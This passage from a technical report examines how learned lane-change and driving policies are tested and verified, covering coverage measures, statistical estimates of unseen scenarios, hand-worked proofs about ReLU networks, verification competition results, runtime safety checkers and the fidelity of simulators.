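
### Neuron coverage

*DiCriTest* cites DeepXplore (2017) and DeepGauge (2018), which adapted the idea of code coverage to neural networks. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeded a set threshold in at least one test.

The example policy has 128 hidden units. If each responds to about half of all random inputs, twenty tests will almost certainly activate all of them, bringing coverage to 100%. Those tests still have only a 0.25% chance of finding the defect above, which depends on a combination of units. Recording which units are active together is more informative, but 128 units allow about 3 × 10³⁸ patterns, so the tester can never cover more than a tiny fraction.

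An experiment on whether coverage predicts fault finding should compare test sets of the same size, because larger sets tend to have both higher coverage and more failures. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) cites a preliminary study of this question for reinforcement learning and another for neural networks in general. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) saw no indication yet of how data quality measures, which they say include coverage, help to find or reduce defects.

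Sahu and Carlan then used several such measures, including neuron activation patterns, to extend the test data for a stop-sign recogniser and a network that finds railway tracks in images. Both networks performed worse on the extended data, and Sahu and Carlan take this as evidence that the new tests are good at revealing defects. But their process also filters new test data by how much it lowers performance, so the drop is partly built into the method, and we cannot tell from the experiment how much of it is due to coverage.

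### Combinations and scenario types

Combinatorial coverage avoids the 10¹³ tests. The tester divides each input into ten classes and requires only that, for every small group of inputs, each combination of classes appears in at least one test. The thirteen inputs form 78 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of classes, which makes 7,800 combinations. Each test covers 78 of them, so covering them all takes at least 100 tests. Covering every combination for groups of three inputs takes at least 1,000.

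The example defect involves three inputs, so one might expect three-way coverage to find it. But the classes are 20 metres and 6 m/s wide, and the defect fills only a sixteenth of each of the two class combinations in which it lies. If the tester picks random values within each class, the chance of success is about 12%, the same as for 1,000 random tests:

| Stopping rule | Tests | Chance of finding the example defect |
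|---|---|---|
| Every hidden unit active at least once | about 20 | 0.25% |
| Every pair of input classes | at least 100 | from about 1% |
| Every combination of three input classes | at least 1,000 | from about 12% |
| Limit of 3/n below 1 in 8,000 | 24,000 | 95% |
| Every point of the ten-step grid | 10¹³ | 0% |

Narrower classes would help, but the tester would need to know the defect's width to choose them. Combinatorial coverage is more useful for inputs with natural classes, such as road type or rain, and for finding combinations missing from a test set, such as lane changes at night. It also does not account for how likely a combination is, and Sahu and Carlan warn that their measure may require images with sunshine, snow and a rainbow together.

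Scenario coverage counts types of event, such as a cut-in or a merging lorry. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, a review of 159 articles, found that most methods for generating scenarios focus more on moving road users than on other aspects, such as road surface or roadworks. Purely random generation was very rare. The review concludes that the generated scenarios do not meet the requirements implied by ISO 21448, such as coverage of the whole operational design domain.

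Without a threshold, testers cannot use a coverage figure to decide when to stop, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* found no threshold in the literature. It also points out that more data may never lead to full coverage. For example, if the recording vehicles never drive at night, more daytime driving will not add any night-time scenarios.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

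Developers cannot test the unknown hazardous scenarios that ISO 21448 addresses, but they can estimate how often these occur from the rate at which new ones still appear. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species they have not yet found.

Suppose a developer sorts 20,000 independently recorded lane changes into types, and 30 of these types occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical formula, divides 30 by 20,000 to give a probability of about 0.15% that the next lane change is of an unseen type. In the worst case, where the policy fails on every unseen type, these types alone could cause 1.5 failures per 1,000 lane changes. This rate is much too high to accept, although the true rate is probably far lower.

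The calculation can also start from a single scenario type. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes how Hauer and colleagues calculate the probability that a scenario type of a given frequency is still missing from the data. If a type occurs in 1 of 10,000 lane changes, the chance that it is absent from 20,000 lane changes is 13.5%. If there are a hundred such types, the developer should expect 13 or 14 to be missing.

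Both estimates depend on how the developer defines a type. If "car approaching on the left" is one type whatever else is on the road, few types will occur only once and the unseen share will look small. That definition would hide the example defect, which occurs only when there is also a lorry ahead. The estimates also require recordings from ordinary driving. A guided search like the one in *AV Fuzzer* may stop finding new types only because it keeps testing similar situations.

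### Extrapolating from near misses

Some recent proposals try to predict rare accidents from less serious events. For the lane-change policy, a developer could record the hardest braking it forces on another driver each hour. The developer could then fit a formula from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also used for floods, to the recorded values. With the fitted formula, the developer can estimate how often the braking required would exceed what a driver can achieve, even if this has not happened yet.

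*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes this approach as very promising. In studies of recorded human driving, the approach predicted collision rates consistent with accident statistics and needed far less driving than the 3/n limit requires. But the results varied with the measure of danger used, and there are no agreed criteria for choosing one.

The paper assesses nine other ways to reduce road testing, including importance sampling, redundancy and simulation, and finds that none can fully replace it. The same difficulty arose with ISO/TS 5083. A draft suggested that Level 3 systems need about as much road testing as current Level 2 systems, whereas the usual calculation gives distances too long to drive.

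Extrapolation also assumes that accidents are more extreme versions of near misses. This is plausible for a policy that sometimes leaves slightly too little room. But a policy that overlooks motorcycles may keep a generous distance from every car, so its near-miss data would show no problem until the policy encountered a motorcycle.

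## Can a learned decision component be proved safe, or guarded by something that can?

Even ten trillion tests of the lane-change policy can miss a defect between the tested values. A mathematical proof can rule out such a defect because it covers every value in a range. Verification tools now produce proofs for networks much larger than the example policy, but most of these proofs cover a single decision and assume the input is correct. Some developers therefore also put a separate checker between the learned planner and the vehicle's controls.

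### What a proof about a network states

Formal verification of a neural network establishes that for every input in a set X, the output has a property P. Local robustness, meaning that small input changes leave the decision unchanged, is one such property. The rear-vehicle rule is another:

π(x) ≠ *move left* for every x in X

Here X contains every situation in which the car behind on the left would have to brake at more than 3 m/s². If d is the gap to that car and c its closing speed, the condition is c²/(2d) > 3, or c² > 6d.

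Many tools take X as a box, with a fixed range for each input, but this region has a curved edge. The tester can cover most of the region with many boxes. A box lies entirely inside the region if its lowest closing speed and largest gap meet the condition. For gaps of 10 to 20 metres and closing speeds of 12 to 16 m/s, 12² = 144 is greater than 6 × 20 = 120, so the policy must not move left anywhere in this box. Smaller boxes leave a thinner strip uncovered along the curve, but some of it always remains.

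### A network of two units, worked by hand

Most of the networks below consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a tiny policy considers only d and c and has two such units:

h₁ = max(0, d − c)

h₂ = max(0, d − 12)

score = h₁ − h₂ − 1

It moves left if the score is positive. With a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 5 m/s, h₁ is 15, h₂ is 8 and the score is 6, so it moves left. This is acceptable because the car behind would have to brake at only 0.6 m/s².

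To prove that the policy never moves left in the box above, one can go through the four combinations of units that are on (positive) or off (zero):

| First unit | Second unit | Score | Highest score in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 11 − c | −1, at c = 12 |
| Off | On | 11 − d | −1, at d = 12 |
| On | Off | d − c − 1 | −1, at d = c = 12 |
| Off | Off | −1 | −1 |

The score never exceeds −1, so the policy keeps its lane at every one of the infinitely many points in the box.

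A computer does the same with linear constraints and yes-or-no choices. In this box, d − c lies between −6 and 8. The first unit becomes four inequalities with a variable b that is either 0 or 1:

h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ d − c, h₁ ≤ 8b, h₁ ≤ d − c + 6(1 − b)

These constraints force h₁ to equal d − c if b is 1 and zero if b is 0. The tool adds the constraints for the second unit and the condition that the score is positive, then searches for values that satisfy all of them. If it shows that none exist, the problem is unsatisfiable and the property holds. This approach is called mixed-integer linear programming.

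If such values exist, they are a counterexample. In a second box, with gaps of 10 to 16 metres and closing speeds of 10 to 16 m/s, the policy must also keep its lane everywhere, because 10² exceeds 6 × 16. But at a gap of 13 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the score is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the policy moves left, which would force the car behind to brake at 3.8 m/s². A tester can run the network on these two numbers and confirm the mistake without trusting the tool.

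### Why size matters, and how bounds help

Each additional unit can double the number of combinations. The example policy's 128 hidden units have about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations, too many for any computer to check one by one. Many can be ruled out because a unit may stay on or stay off throughout a small box. The difficulty therefore depends on how many units can switch as well as on how many there are. Relusplitter makes test problems for verifiers by rewriting a network so that more of its units can switch. The rewritten network computes the same function but is harder to verify.

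Bound propagation avoids most of the combinations. In its simplest form, the tool computes a range for each value in the network from the ranges in the previous layer. In the first box, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 8, so the score is at most 8 − 0 − 1 = 7. This bound is correct but useless, because it combines the highest h₁ with the lowest h₂, which never occur together.

Better methods bound each unit by straight lines in the inputs, so the bounds reflect that both units depend on d. In the example, h₁ is at most 4/7 × (d − c + 6), and h₂ is at least d − 12. Together these cap the score at about 3.3. Adjusting the slope of the second line lowers the cap to 2.4, but the true maximum is −1. The tool still cannot decide, because a positive bound neither rules out a move left nor shows that the policy ever makes one.

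The tool can then split the problem, for instance by whether the first unit is on. If it is on, the score is at most (d − c) − (d − 12) − 1 = 11 − c, which is never above −1 in this box. If it is off, the score is −h₂ − 1, which is also never above −1. One split completes the proof with two cases instead of four. This combination of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound. On a large network, the tool may need so many splits that it runs out of time before deciding whether the property holds.

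### A motorway predictor in 2017

Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, applied mixed-integer constraints to a network close to the example policy. It had 84 inputs, covering the vehicle's own speed profile, its nearest neighbours in each direction and the road condition. It suggested a sideways speed and an acceleration, as a probability distribution. The safety requirement was that it must never suggest a large speed to the left while another vehicle is there. After checking that the training data contained no such behaviour, the researchers calculated the highest mean speed to the left that each of six networks could suggest in that situation:

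| Units in four layers | Highest sideways speed | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.69 m/s | 5 seconds |
| 80 | 0.47 m/s | 9 minutes |
| 100 | 2.11 m/s | 28 seconds |
| 160 | 1.96 m/s | 11 minutes |
| 200 | 1.73 m/s | 3.7 hours |
| 240 | Time-out, but proved to be at most 3 m/s | 3.1 hours for the proof |

All the networks learned from the same data, but some did not meet the safety requirement, so clean training data did not remove the need to check the trained networks. For the largest network, proving a fixed limit was easier than finding the exact maximum.

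The limit of 3 m/s is too high to be reassuring. At that speed, a car crosses a 3.5-metre lane in 1.2 seconds. Even at the lowest value in the table, 0.47 m/s, it would cross in 7.5 seconds if the network kept outputting that value. The proofs are sound, but they do not show that the predictor keeps out of an occupied lane.

### A parking policy and a proof about three points

Bellotti, Berta and colleagues, in *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, used Marabou, an open-source verifier that combines linear programming with logical case analysis, to check a policy that had learned to park a simulated Audi by reinforcement learning. The policy takes 61 lidar distances and some vehicle signals from each of the last five frames, and outputs throttle, brake, steering and reverse. The researchers defined two dangerous output ranges for each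 of three situations with other vehicles nearby, such as strong acceleration with a sharp left turn. Marabou reported that the policy could not produce an output in either range in any of the three situations.

This result is weaker than it sounds because the inputs were three recorded points without noise, and running the network once on each would give the same answer as a proof. Bellotti and colleagues leave ranges of inputs to future work.

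They then added random noise to the lidar distances and ran Marabou 1,000 times for each setting, which is randomized testing with a verifier as the oracle. In one of the six cases, the policy chose the dangerous output in 11% of the runs at some noise levels. At higher levels it often stood still instead, although it hadn't been trained to do so.

### Which images belong in the set?

For an end-to-end model, the tester has to describe a set of images, and nobody can write down a formula for "all images with a car on the left". *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) examined a standby network from Audi that computes the next waypoint. The researchers applied exact methods only to the layers near the output and used machine learning to characterise the input condition. They note that a network that reduces an image to a few numbers discards information irrelevant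 to its output, so the layers near the output may no longer contain the information needed to specify the tester's condition.

Another option is to let every pixel vary by a small amount. But Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, object that a range wide enough to include a night-time image also includes images that no camera could produce. They therefore rendered the same view twice in the driving simulator CARLA, once in clear conditions and once in fog, at night or in low sun, and blended the two:

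x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_condition − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

The thousands of pixels now depend on one unknown number, s, and bound propagation can cover every value of s. Ghalan and colleagues verified four steering networks with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLUs. The calculation for 133 camera positions on one road took minutes on a single graphics processor.

The property limits how far the steering may drift from its value on the clear image. At 20 mph, the simulated car has 0.67 metres of room on each side of its lane. From a simple model of the car's motion, the researchers derived a limit of 1.2% of full steering, or 0.84 degrees. An error of this size uses up the 0.67 metres if it lasts about 1.85 seconds.

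Without further driving, the method identified conditions in which the networks trained only on clear images failed. It also showed that testing with full-strength images is not enough, because one policy looked safe at full strength but made its largest error at an intermediate strength. A conventional test campaign could easily have missed that error.

Ghalan and colleagues compare their calculation with testing all 10¹³³ combinations of ten strengths at each of 133 positions. This exaggerates the calculation's advantage, because each image has its own bound and the fair comparison is therefore with 1,330 runs of the network. Those runs take very little time but leave the strengths between those ten untested.

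The proof also does not cover all fog, because a half-and-half blend of a clear and a foggy image may not look like light fog. The researchers left out rain because CARLA renders it partly at random. They fitted the time an error persists to driving on one road, then used that value on the other. The limit on the steering output is therefore proved, but the conclusion that the car stays in its lane rests on simulation.

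### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The best evidence on scale comes from an annual competition in which tools work on the same problems with hardware of equal cost. In the previous round, eight teams took part, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A year later, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. Its results on five sets of problems show how uneven the progress is:

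| Network | Size | Problems | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Adaptive cruise control | Not stated | 50 | 34 | 16 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Image classifier for 200 classes | 3.6 million parameters | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 |

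The aircraft networks most resemble the lane-change policy. Each has 300 units and recommends one of five turns. Early tools could take days to check one property and sometimes never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes each. The example policy has fewer units but more inputs. The two best tools also handled another set of problems, with 30 inputs and a network of about 4,000 parameters, without difficulty. Proving the rear-vehicle rule for the example policy, or finding a counterexample, therefore looks feasible, although input ranges as wide as the whole operational design domain would need to be split many times.

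VGG16 has twice as many parameters as KE:SAI's end-to-end driving model. But those 18 proofs concern pixel changes in particular images, and some concern changes to a single pixel. They do not cover anything as broad as "every motorway scene with a car on the left".

The type of network also matters, because transformers, the architecture behind large language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The competition's transformers are deliberately shallow and narrow, and each pixel could change by only one brightness step out of 255, yet the winner left 77 of 200 problems undecided. The version of NVIDIA's Alpamayo planned for use in cars has roughly 2 billion parameters, about 26,000 times as many as the larger of these transformers. Current tools cannot realistically produce a proof about the whole network for planners of that kind.

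### Can one trust the verifier?

A verifier is software and can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues count 94 wrong verdicts or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

Such counts cannot reveal every error, because the organisers treat a claimed proof as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than the winner. The people who assembled these problems had removed most of those with counterexamples, so the scores would be the same even if some of ACT's proofs were faulty. ACT gave ten wrong verdicts on other problems.

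Rounding is another difficulty. Most verifiers model exact arithmetic, but a vehicle's computer rounds at every step. On the cruise-control problems, the winner proved 34 of 50 properties and Vibecheck refuted 17, so their results conflict on at least one, yet neither lost points. The rules allow counterexamples that break the property only within a rounding margin of 0.0001, which probably explains the conflict. A developer can guard against rounding errors by proving a slightly stricter property than required. The proof should also apply to the converted network that runs in the vehicle, because conversion changes the numbers.

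In the longer term, the organisers want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Such proofs would help a safety case more than a higher score would, because a reviewer would have to trust only the small checking program.

### From one decision to a whole drive

Even if a tool has proved that the lane-change policy never breaks the rear-vehicle rule, the policy can still stay behind a lorry until it is too close to brake and has no gap on the left. Each decision is "keep lane", which the rule always allows. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) makes the general point that verifying such policies must cover more than the relation between one input and one output, because each decision influences the situations that follow.

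Closed-loop reachability analysis extends the proof over time. The tool starts with a range of situations, calculates every decision the network could make in it, and uses a model of the vehicles to work out the range of situations that can follow. It then repeats the process. Suppose the policy's vehicle keeps its lane and speed, while the driver behind on the left may brake at up to 2 m/s² or accelerate at up to 1 m/s²:

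| Time | Gap to the car behind | Closing speed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 to 41 m | 5 to 6 m/s |
| 1 s | 33.5 to 37 m | 3 to 7 m/s |
| 2 s | 26 to 35 m | 1 to 8 m/s |
| 3 s | 17.5 to 35 m | −1 to 9 m/s |
| 4 s | 8 to 37 m | −3 to 10 m/s |

For the first three seconds, even the worst combination in each row would allow a lane change. After four seconds, the range includes a car 8 metres behind and closing at 10 m/s, so the tool has to prove that the policy keeps its lane there. If the policy might choose either "keep lane" or "move left" within a range, the tool has to follow both branches.

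The ranges in this table grow only because one driver's behaviour is unknown. The example policy has six neighbours, and the tool's approximations widen the ranges further. After a few more seconds, the calculated range is likely to include a collision that could never happen, in which case the analysis cannot prove the policy safe. CORA and NNV, two of the tools in the competition, also perform this type of analysis. The CORA team's example is a network that keeps a car at a safe distance for a limited time.

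Proving that a vehicle stays safe indefinitely requires an invariant, a set of safe situations that the vehicle never leaves once inside. A set of safe situations qualifies if every step that starts inside it also ends inside it. The competition included 12 problems of this type, with two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters. The best tools proved six and refuted six.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* that no collisions occur on a motorway during a drive of any length. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. The proof allows reaction times and braking forces to change during the drive, but it covers only a single lane with cars ahead or behind. It does not cover lane changes, which are the example policy's only task.

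Prebet and colleagues also found that the written specification did not match the simulator used to train the network. They tried to repair the differences and then found numerous counterexamples that pointed to faults in the training environment. A proof holds only for the mathematical model of the traffic, and here that model differed even from a simple simulator.

### The proof assumes that the scene is right

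If the sensors miss a motorcycle on the left, the thirteen input numbers describe an empty lane. "Move left" is then the correct output for that input, so even a valid proof about the policy will not prevent the crash.

The tester can allow for small measurement errors by enlarging X, which adds the same kind of safety margin as in robustness testing. This does not help when a vehicle is missed entirely, because a rule that allowed for an undetected motorcycle in every seemingly empty lane would forbid all lane changes.

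Proofs about the perception network could close part of this gap, but in the 2026 competition no tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties for three networks that recognise traffic signs. The winner found counterexamples for 36 of them.

The set X also depends on which situations its author thought of. Marko and colleagues argue that nobody can define an operational design domain completely, since anything physically possible can happen. Even on a motorway, where designers know the typical conditions well, a cyclist or pedestrian may appear. A policy that receives only gaps and speeds might handle the cyclist correctly, but a proof whose speed range starts at 60 km/h does not cover a cyclist travelling at 20 km/h.

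### One cycle with a runtime checker

A runtime checker makes it possible to leave the network unproved. The learned planner proposes a decision, and a separate, simpler component accepts or replaces it. Engineers then have to verify only the checker and its replacement manoeuvres. One cycle for the lane-change policy could run as follows:

1. The vehicle drives at 25 m/s. The object list contains a lorry 34 metres ahead that is 5 m/s slower, and a car 17 metres behind on the left that is closing at 10 m/s.
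2. The policy proposes "move left".
3. The checker applies the driver model of UN Regulation No. 157. As in the earlier comparison of oracles, the driver behind would have to brake harder than the model allows, so the checker rejects the lane change.
4. The checker examines the replacement, which is to stay in the lane and slow down to the lorry's speed. This takes 0.4 m/s², and the checker passes the manoeuvre on to the controller.
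5. A tenth of a second later, the cycle starts again with new measurements.

Steps 3 and 4 are a few lines of arithmetic, which engineers can review, test and prove like ordinary software. The checker can also support a claim about the whole drive, because it accepts a proposal only if a safe replacement manoeuvre will still be available afterwards. If such a manoeuvre is available at the start of the drive, and the checker switches to the available manoeuvre whenever a proposal fails, the vehicle will always have a safe option, whatever the network proposes. This is the same reasoning as for an invariant, and Prebet and colleagues present their motorway proof as a foundation for such checks.

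The guarantee depends on the checker's model. If the driver behind takes two seconds to react, the calculation in step 3 is wrong, and so is every decision based on it.

### What developers say, and what to measure

Waymo wrote in August 2026 that a layer of this kind is non-negotiable for safely expanding a driverless service. The layer acts as a "hard backstop" if a proposed path breaks a limit or risks a collision. But Waymo also describes it as AI-based, using reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, so it differs from the checker above. If learned parts help decide whether a path is acceptable, they raise the same verification problem as the planner. Fixed physical limits inside the layer could still be simple enough to prove, but Waymo does not explain how it divides the work between these limits and the learned parts.

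NVIDIA plans to have an arbitration layer choose between a conventional and a learned trajectory, which raises a similar question about how the arbitration works.

Waymo's description of the layer contains no figures for the collisions it prevents or the harmless manoeuvres it blocks. Without both figures, an outsider cannot judge how much the layer contributes. A developer could measure both by running the same closed-loop scenarios with and without the layer. For each rejected proposal, a second simulation would show what would have happened if the layer had accepted it.

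Needless interventions can easily outnumber useful ones. Suppose 1 in 1,000 proposed lane changes is dangerous, and the checker rejects 99% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 proposals, it stops 99 of the 100 dangerous lane changes but also 999 harmless ones. About ten out of eleven interventions are then unnecessary, although the checker is right 99% of the time. Staying in the lane a little longer usually only delays the vehicle, but an unnecessary emergency stop is itself a hazard.

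### Shared errors

A checker that reads the same object list as the planner misses the same vehicles, so multiplying their failure rates can greatly underestimate how often both fail. If the policy proposes a dangerous lane change once in 1,000 times and the checker misses 1 in 100 of those, multiplication gives one failure in 100,000. But if a tenth of the dangerous proposals happen because perception missed a vehicle, the checker passes all of them. Even if it still misses only 1 in 100 of the others, the combined rate is about 1 in 9,000, eleven times the calculated figure.

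A separate sensor for the checker, such as a rear radar with its own simple processing, would remove part of this overlap. It would also add false detections and therefore needless interventions. The trade-off seems worthwhile for lane changes, where a false alarm usually means waiting a few seconds.

A checker's errors matter most for policies trained with a fixed safety module in place, because the checker is then the only protection against bad gaps.

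### Rules too cautious to drive by

A checker needs worst-case assumptions, and these can make driving impractical. With the values used earlier for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a car must stay 58 metres behind another when both travel at 25 m/s. If drivers in the left lane keep a two-second distance, the gaps between them are only 50 metres, so a checker with these values would never let the vehicle into that lane.

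Looser values solve this problem but weaken the guarantee. For example, a proof based on both cars braking equally hard doesn't cover a car with worn tyres behind one with good brakes. A developer can compare the chosen values with measurements from real traffic.

An overcautious checker can also lead the policy to make worse proposals. If it repeatedly rejects lane changes, the vehicle stays behind a lorry in situations that may have been rare in training, where the policy may perform less well. The developer therefore has to test the policy and checker together, even after verifying the checker on its own.

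### When the fallback is dangerous

The argument relies on a safe replacement manoeuvre. Marko and colleagues require vehicles to enter a safe fallback state as soon as a component proves unsafe. In a car park, that state is easy to find. Bellotti and colleagues see it as an advantage that their parking policy keeps the car still under heavy noise, because the system can then ask the driver to take over. A motorway has no equivalent state. A driver approaching at 130 km/h, with the reaction time and braking assumed in the UN model, needs about 127 metres to stop behind a stationary vehicle, and a Level 4 vehicle may have nobody on board to take over.

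"Keep lane" can also be unsafe. Suppose the vehicle is halfway into the left lane when a fast car appears from behind another. It may be unable to return because a third car has closed up behind the lorry, and finishing the lane change may force the fast car to brake hard. A checker that examined only the start of the manoeuvre then has no safe option left. To prevent this, the checker has to verify in advance that the vehicle can safely abort or finish at every moment of the lane change. This makes the checker more complex and leads it to reject more proposals.

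Sometimes every option breaks a rule. If a lorry ahead loses part of its load while a car follows closely behind the automated vehicle, braking, swerving and continuing may all end in a collision. A checker that can only accept or reject each option cannot identify the least harmful one. A checker that compares how severe the outcomes would be has to predict how other drivers will react, which is the kind of judgement that led developers to use learned planners.

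## Do results from the simulator hold on the road?

Like a runtime checker, a simulator has to predict how other drivers will react, but it also has to imitate the sensors, the tyres and the road. An error in any of these can turn a failed test into a passed one, or the reverse. Most of the evidence about learned planners comes from simulators, so its value depends on how large these errors are. Driving on public roads provides a partial check. Since 2025, recalls and investigations of Waymo's driverless taxis have produced a detailed record of wrong driving decisions that the company's tests missed.

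### One lane change, four outcomes

Suppose the lane-change policy moves the automated vehicle left when a car in that lane is 22 metres behind and closing at 10 m/s, and then holds the vehicle's speed. The outcome depends on how the simulator models the car behind. The reference driver in the table comes from UN Regulation No. 157, and starts to brake after 1.15 seconds with a maximum deceleration of 7.6 m/s².

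| Assumption about the car behind | Outcome |
|---|---|
| It follows its recorded path at constant speed | Collision after 2.2 seconds, at 10 m/s |
| Reference driver on a dry road | No collision; the driver brakes at 4.8 m/s² |
| Reference driver on a wet road, where worn tyres allow only 4 m/s² | Collision at 4 m/s |
| Driver who needs 2 seconds to start braking, on a dry road | Collision at 8.3 m/s |

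The policy makes the same decision in every row, so a reviewer who sees only "pass" or "fail" learns as much about the simulator as about the policy.

In the first row, the collision happens because replayed traffic cannot react. Replay can also hide a failure. If the recorded driver slowed down to let somebody in, the replayed car will slow down too, even if the policy moves over without warning.

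Simulated drivers who react avoid this, but the developer has to model their reactions accurately. Most developers fit such driver models to recorded traffic, and people rarely cut in 10 metres ahead of a fast car, so the recordings contain few reactions to it. The models are therefore least reliable when the planner makes the bad decisions that a tester most wants to examine. Reacting traffic can also be harder for a planner than a replay. In the *REINS* experiments, both planners collided more often when the other cars reacted.

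Vehicle dynamics account for the difference between the second and third rows. They also affect the tested vehicle, because a simulator may carry out each steering command perfectly while a real car lags or drifts. Canevaro and colleagues' experiments showed that persistent errors of this kind can make a planner drive much worse.

A poor sensor model can change the policy's decision. Suppose the simulator reports every car up to 200 metres behind, but the real rear sensor is reliable only up to 80 metres. The policy's vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s, and a car in the next lane is approaching from behind at 45 m/s. In simulation, the car appears in the policy's input ten seconds before it would catch up, so the vehicle stays in its lane. On the road, the car appears only four seconds before it would catch up. Many lane changes take longer than that, so the vehicle may already be halfway across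 by then.

### Tests that change their verdict

Even a simulator with accurate models may give different results when a tester runs the same scenario twice, a problem software engineers call flakiness. Typical causes are random numbers that the tester did not fix and programs that exchange messages at slightly different times in each run. Aliashrafi Jodat (2026), in *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning*, treats flakiness as an inherent problem in simulators for systems that combine software with physical processes, and examines it in driving, aircraft autopilots and computer networks.

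The thesis develops readable rules that predict from a test's inputs whether it will pass. To check whether flakiness makes these rules less accurate, Aliashrafi Jodat ran a set of tests ten times, derived rules from the results and found that their accuracy hardly changed across the repetitions. This does not make the result of any single test more trustworthy, but it is useful for an engineer who wants to know under which conditions a system tends to fail, because a general pattern can hold even when some tests are labelled wrongly.

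The verdict from a single run can be misleading. If the lane-change policy crashes with probability p each time the tester runs a scenario, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% for p = 10%. At that crash rate, the tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash, which takes about an hour and three quarters at the 3.6 minutes per simulation in *AV Fuzzer*. If the developers see the crash, retrain the policy and run the scenario once more, the policy passes 90% of the time even if the retraining changed nothing, and they may record the problem as solved.

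Fixing the random numbers and the message timing makes the test result repeatable, but it can hide a flaw in the decision component. Timing varies in a real vehicle too, so a delay of a few milliseconds should not change the decision. Running the scenario many times and reporting the share of runs that end in a crash is more informative. The tester should also check where the variation comes from. If the vehicle's path is nearly the same in every run and only the simulator's collision sensor responds differently, the fault is in the simulator.

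### What a test track can check

A developer can repeat some simulated scenarios on a closed track and count how many outcomes agree. Repeating the passes matters more than repeating the failures. Suppose a developer repeats 50 of each, and 40 of the failures recur but three of the passes turn into failures. Engineers lose some time on the ten failures that did not recur. The three false passes are a bigger concern, because if 10,000 scenarios passed in simulation, the same proportion would mean about 600 undetected failures.

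With only 50 repeated passes, the true proportion of false passes could easily be twice the measured proportion or a third of it. The repeated scenarios also have to cover the range of the simulated ones, because agreement at closing speeds of 5 m/s is little evidence of agreement at 15 m/s.

Test tracks reproduce the behaviour of tyres, brakes and sensors well, but not that of other people. Drivers hired for a test know that a car is about to cut in, and developers often replace the vehicles most at risk with soft dummies. Feng and colleagues avoided the danger by driving a real car among simulated vehicles. This tests the car's steering and braking, but a traffic model still controls the surrounding vehicles.

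### Open-loop scores and closed-loop driving

An open-loop test uses no simulated traffic, because it only compares the planner's output with a recording. A planner can score well on such a test and still drive badly, as in the copycat problem, where a policy just continues at its current speed.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 recorded samples. In 990 of them the human driver holds a constant speed, and in the other 10 the driver brakes at 3 m/s² for a car ahead. A copycat policy predicts the position three seconds later perfectly in the 990 samples. In the other 10 it still predicts constant speed, so it is wrong by ½ × 3 × 3² = 13.5 metres. Its average error is 13.5 centimetres. A second policy brakes correctly every time, but its predicted positions are always off by 30 centimetres. The copycat's average error is less than half that of the second policy, but in closed loop the copycat runs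 into the car ahead.

Small errors also add up in closed loop. If a policy drifts sideways by 5 centimetres a second, its open-loop error after three seconds is 15 centimetres, and the next sample starts again from the recorded position. In closed loop, the same drift, if uncorrected, moves the vehicle a metre sideways in 20 seconds.

Results from 2026 suggest that a planner's size and the amount of its training data are also poor predictors of how well it drives in closed loop. KE:SAI reports that its small planner outperformed Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's closed-loop simulator. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1 on 80,000 hours of driving, over 40 times as much as KE:SAI used. KE:SAI ran the comparison itself, and about seven hours of its training data came from scenes made for AlpaSim, which may have given its planner an advantage.

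KE:SAI also tested the planner on five other benchmarks without changing its weights. On each, it did about as well as the best published planners that were also trained by imitating human driving, without further closed-loop training. According to KE:SAI, earlier fully open models either ran on a single benchmark or needed separately tuned weights for each one. A good score from one of those earlier models is weak evidence of how it would drive in a different simulator, and even weaker evidence of how it would drive on the road.

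### Learned world models as simulators

A world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will develop, often including the camera images, when the vehicle takes a given action. Developers can use it as a closed-loop simulator. When a planner departs from the recorded path, the recording has no camera images from the vehicle's new position. A world model can generate those images, as well as other drivers' responses. Waymo presented one, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026.

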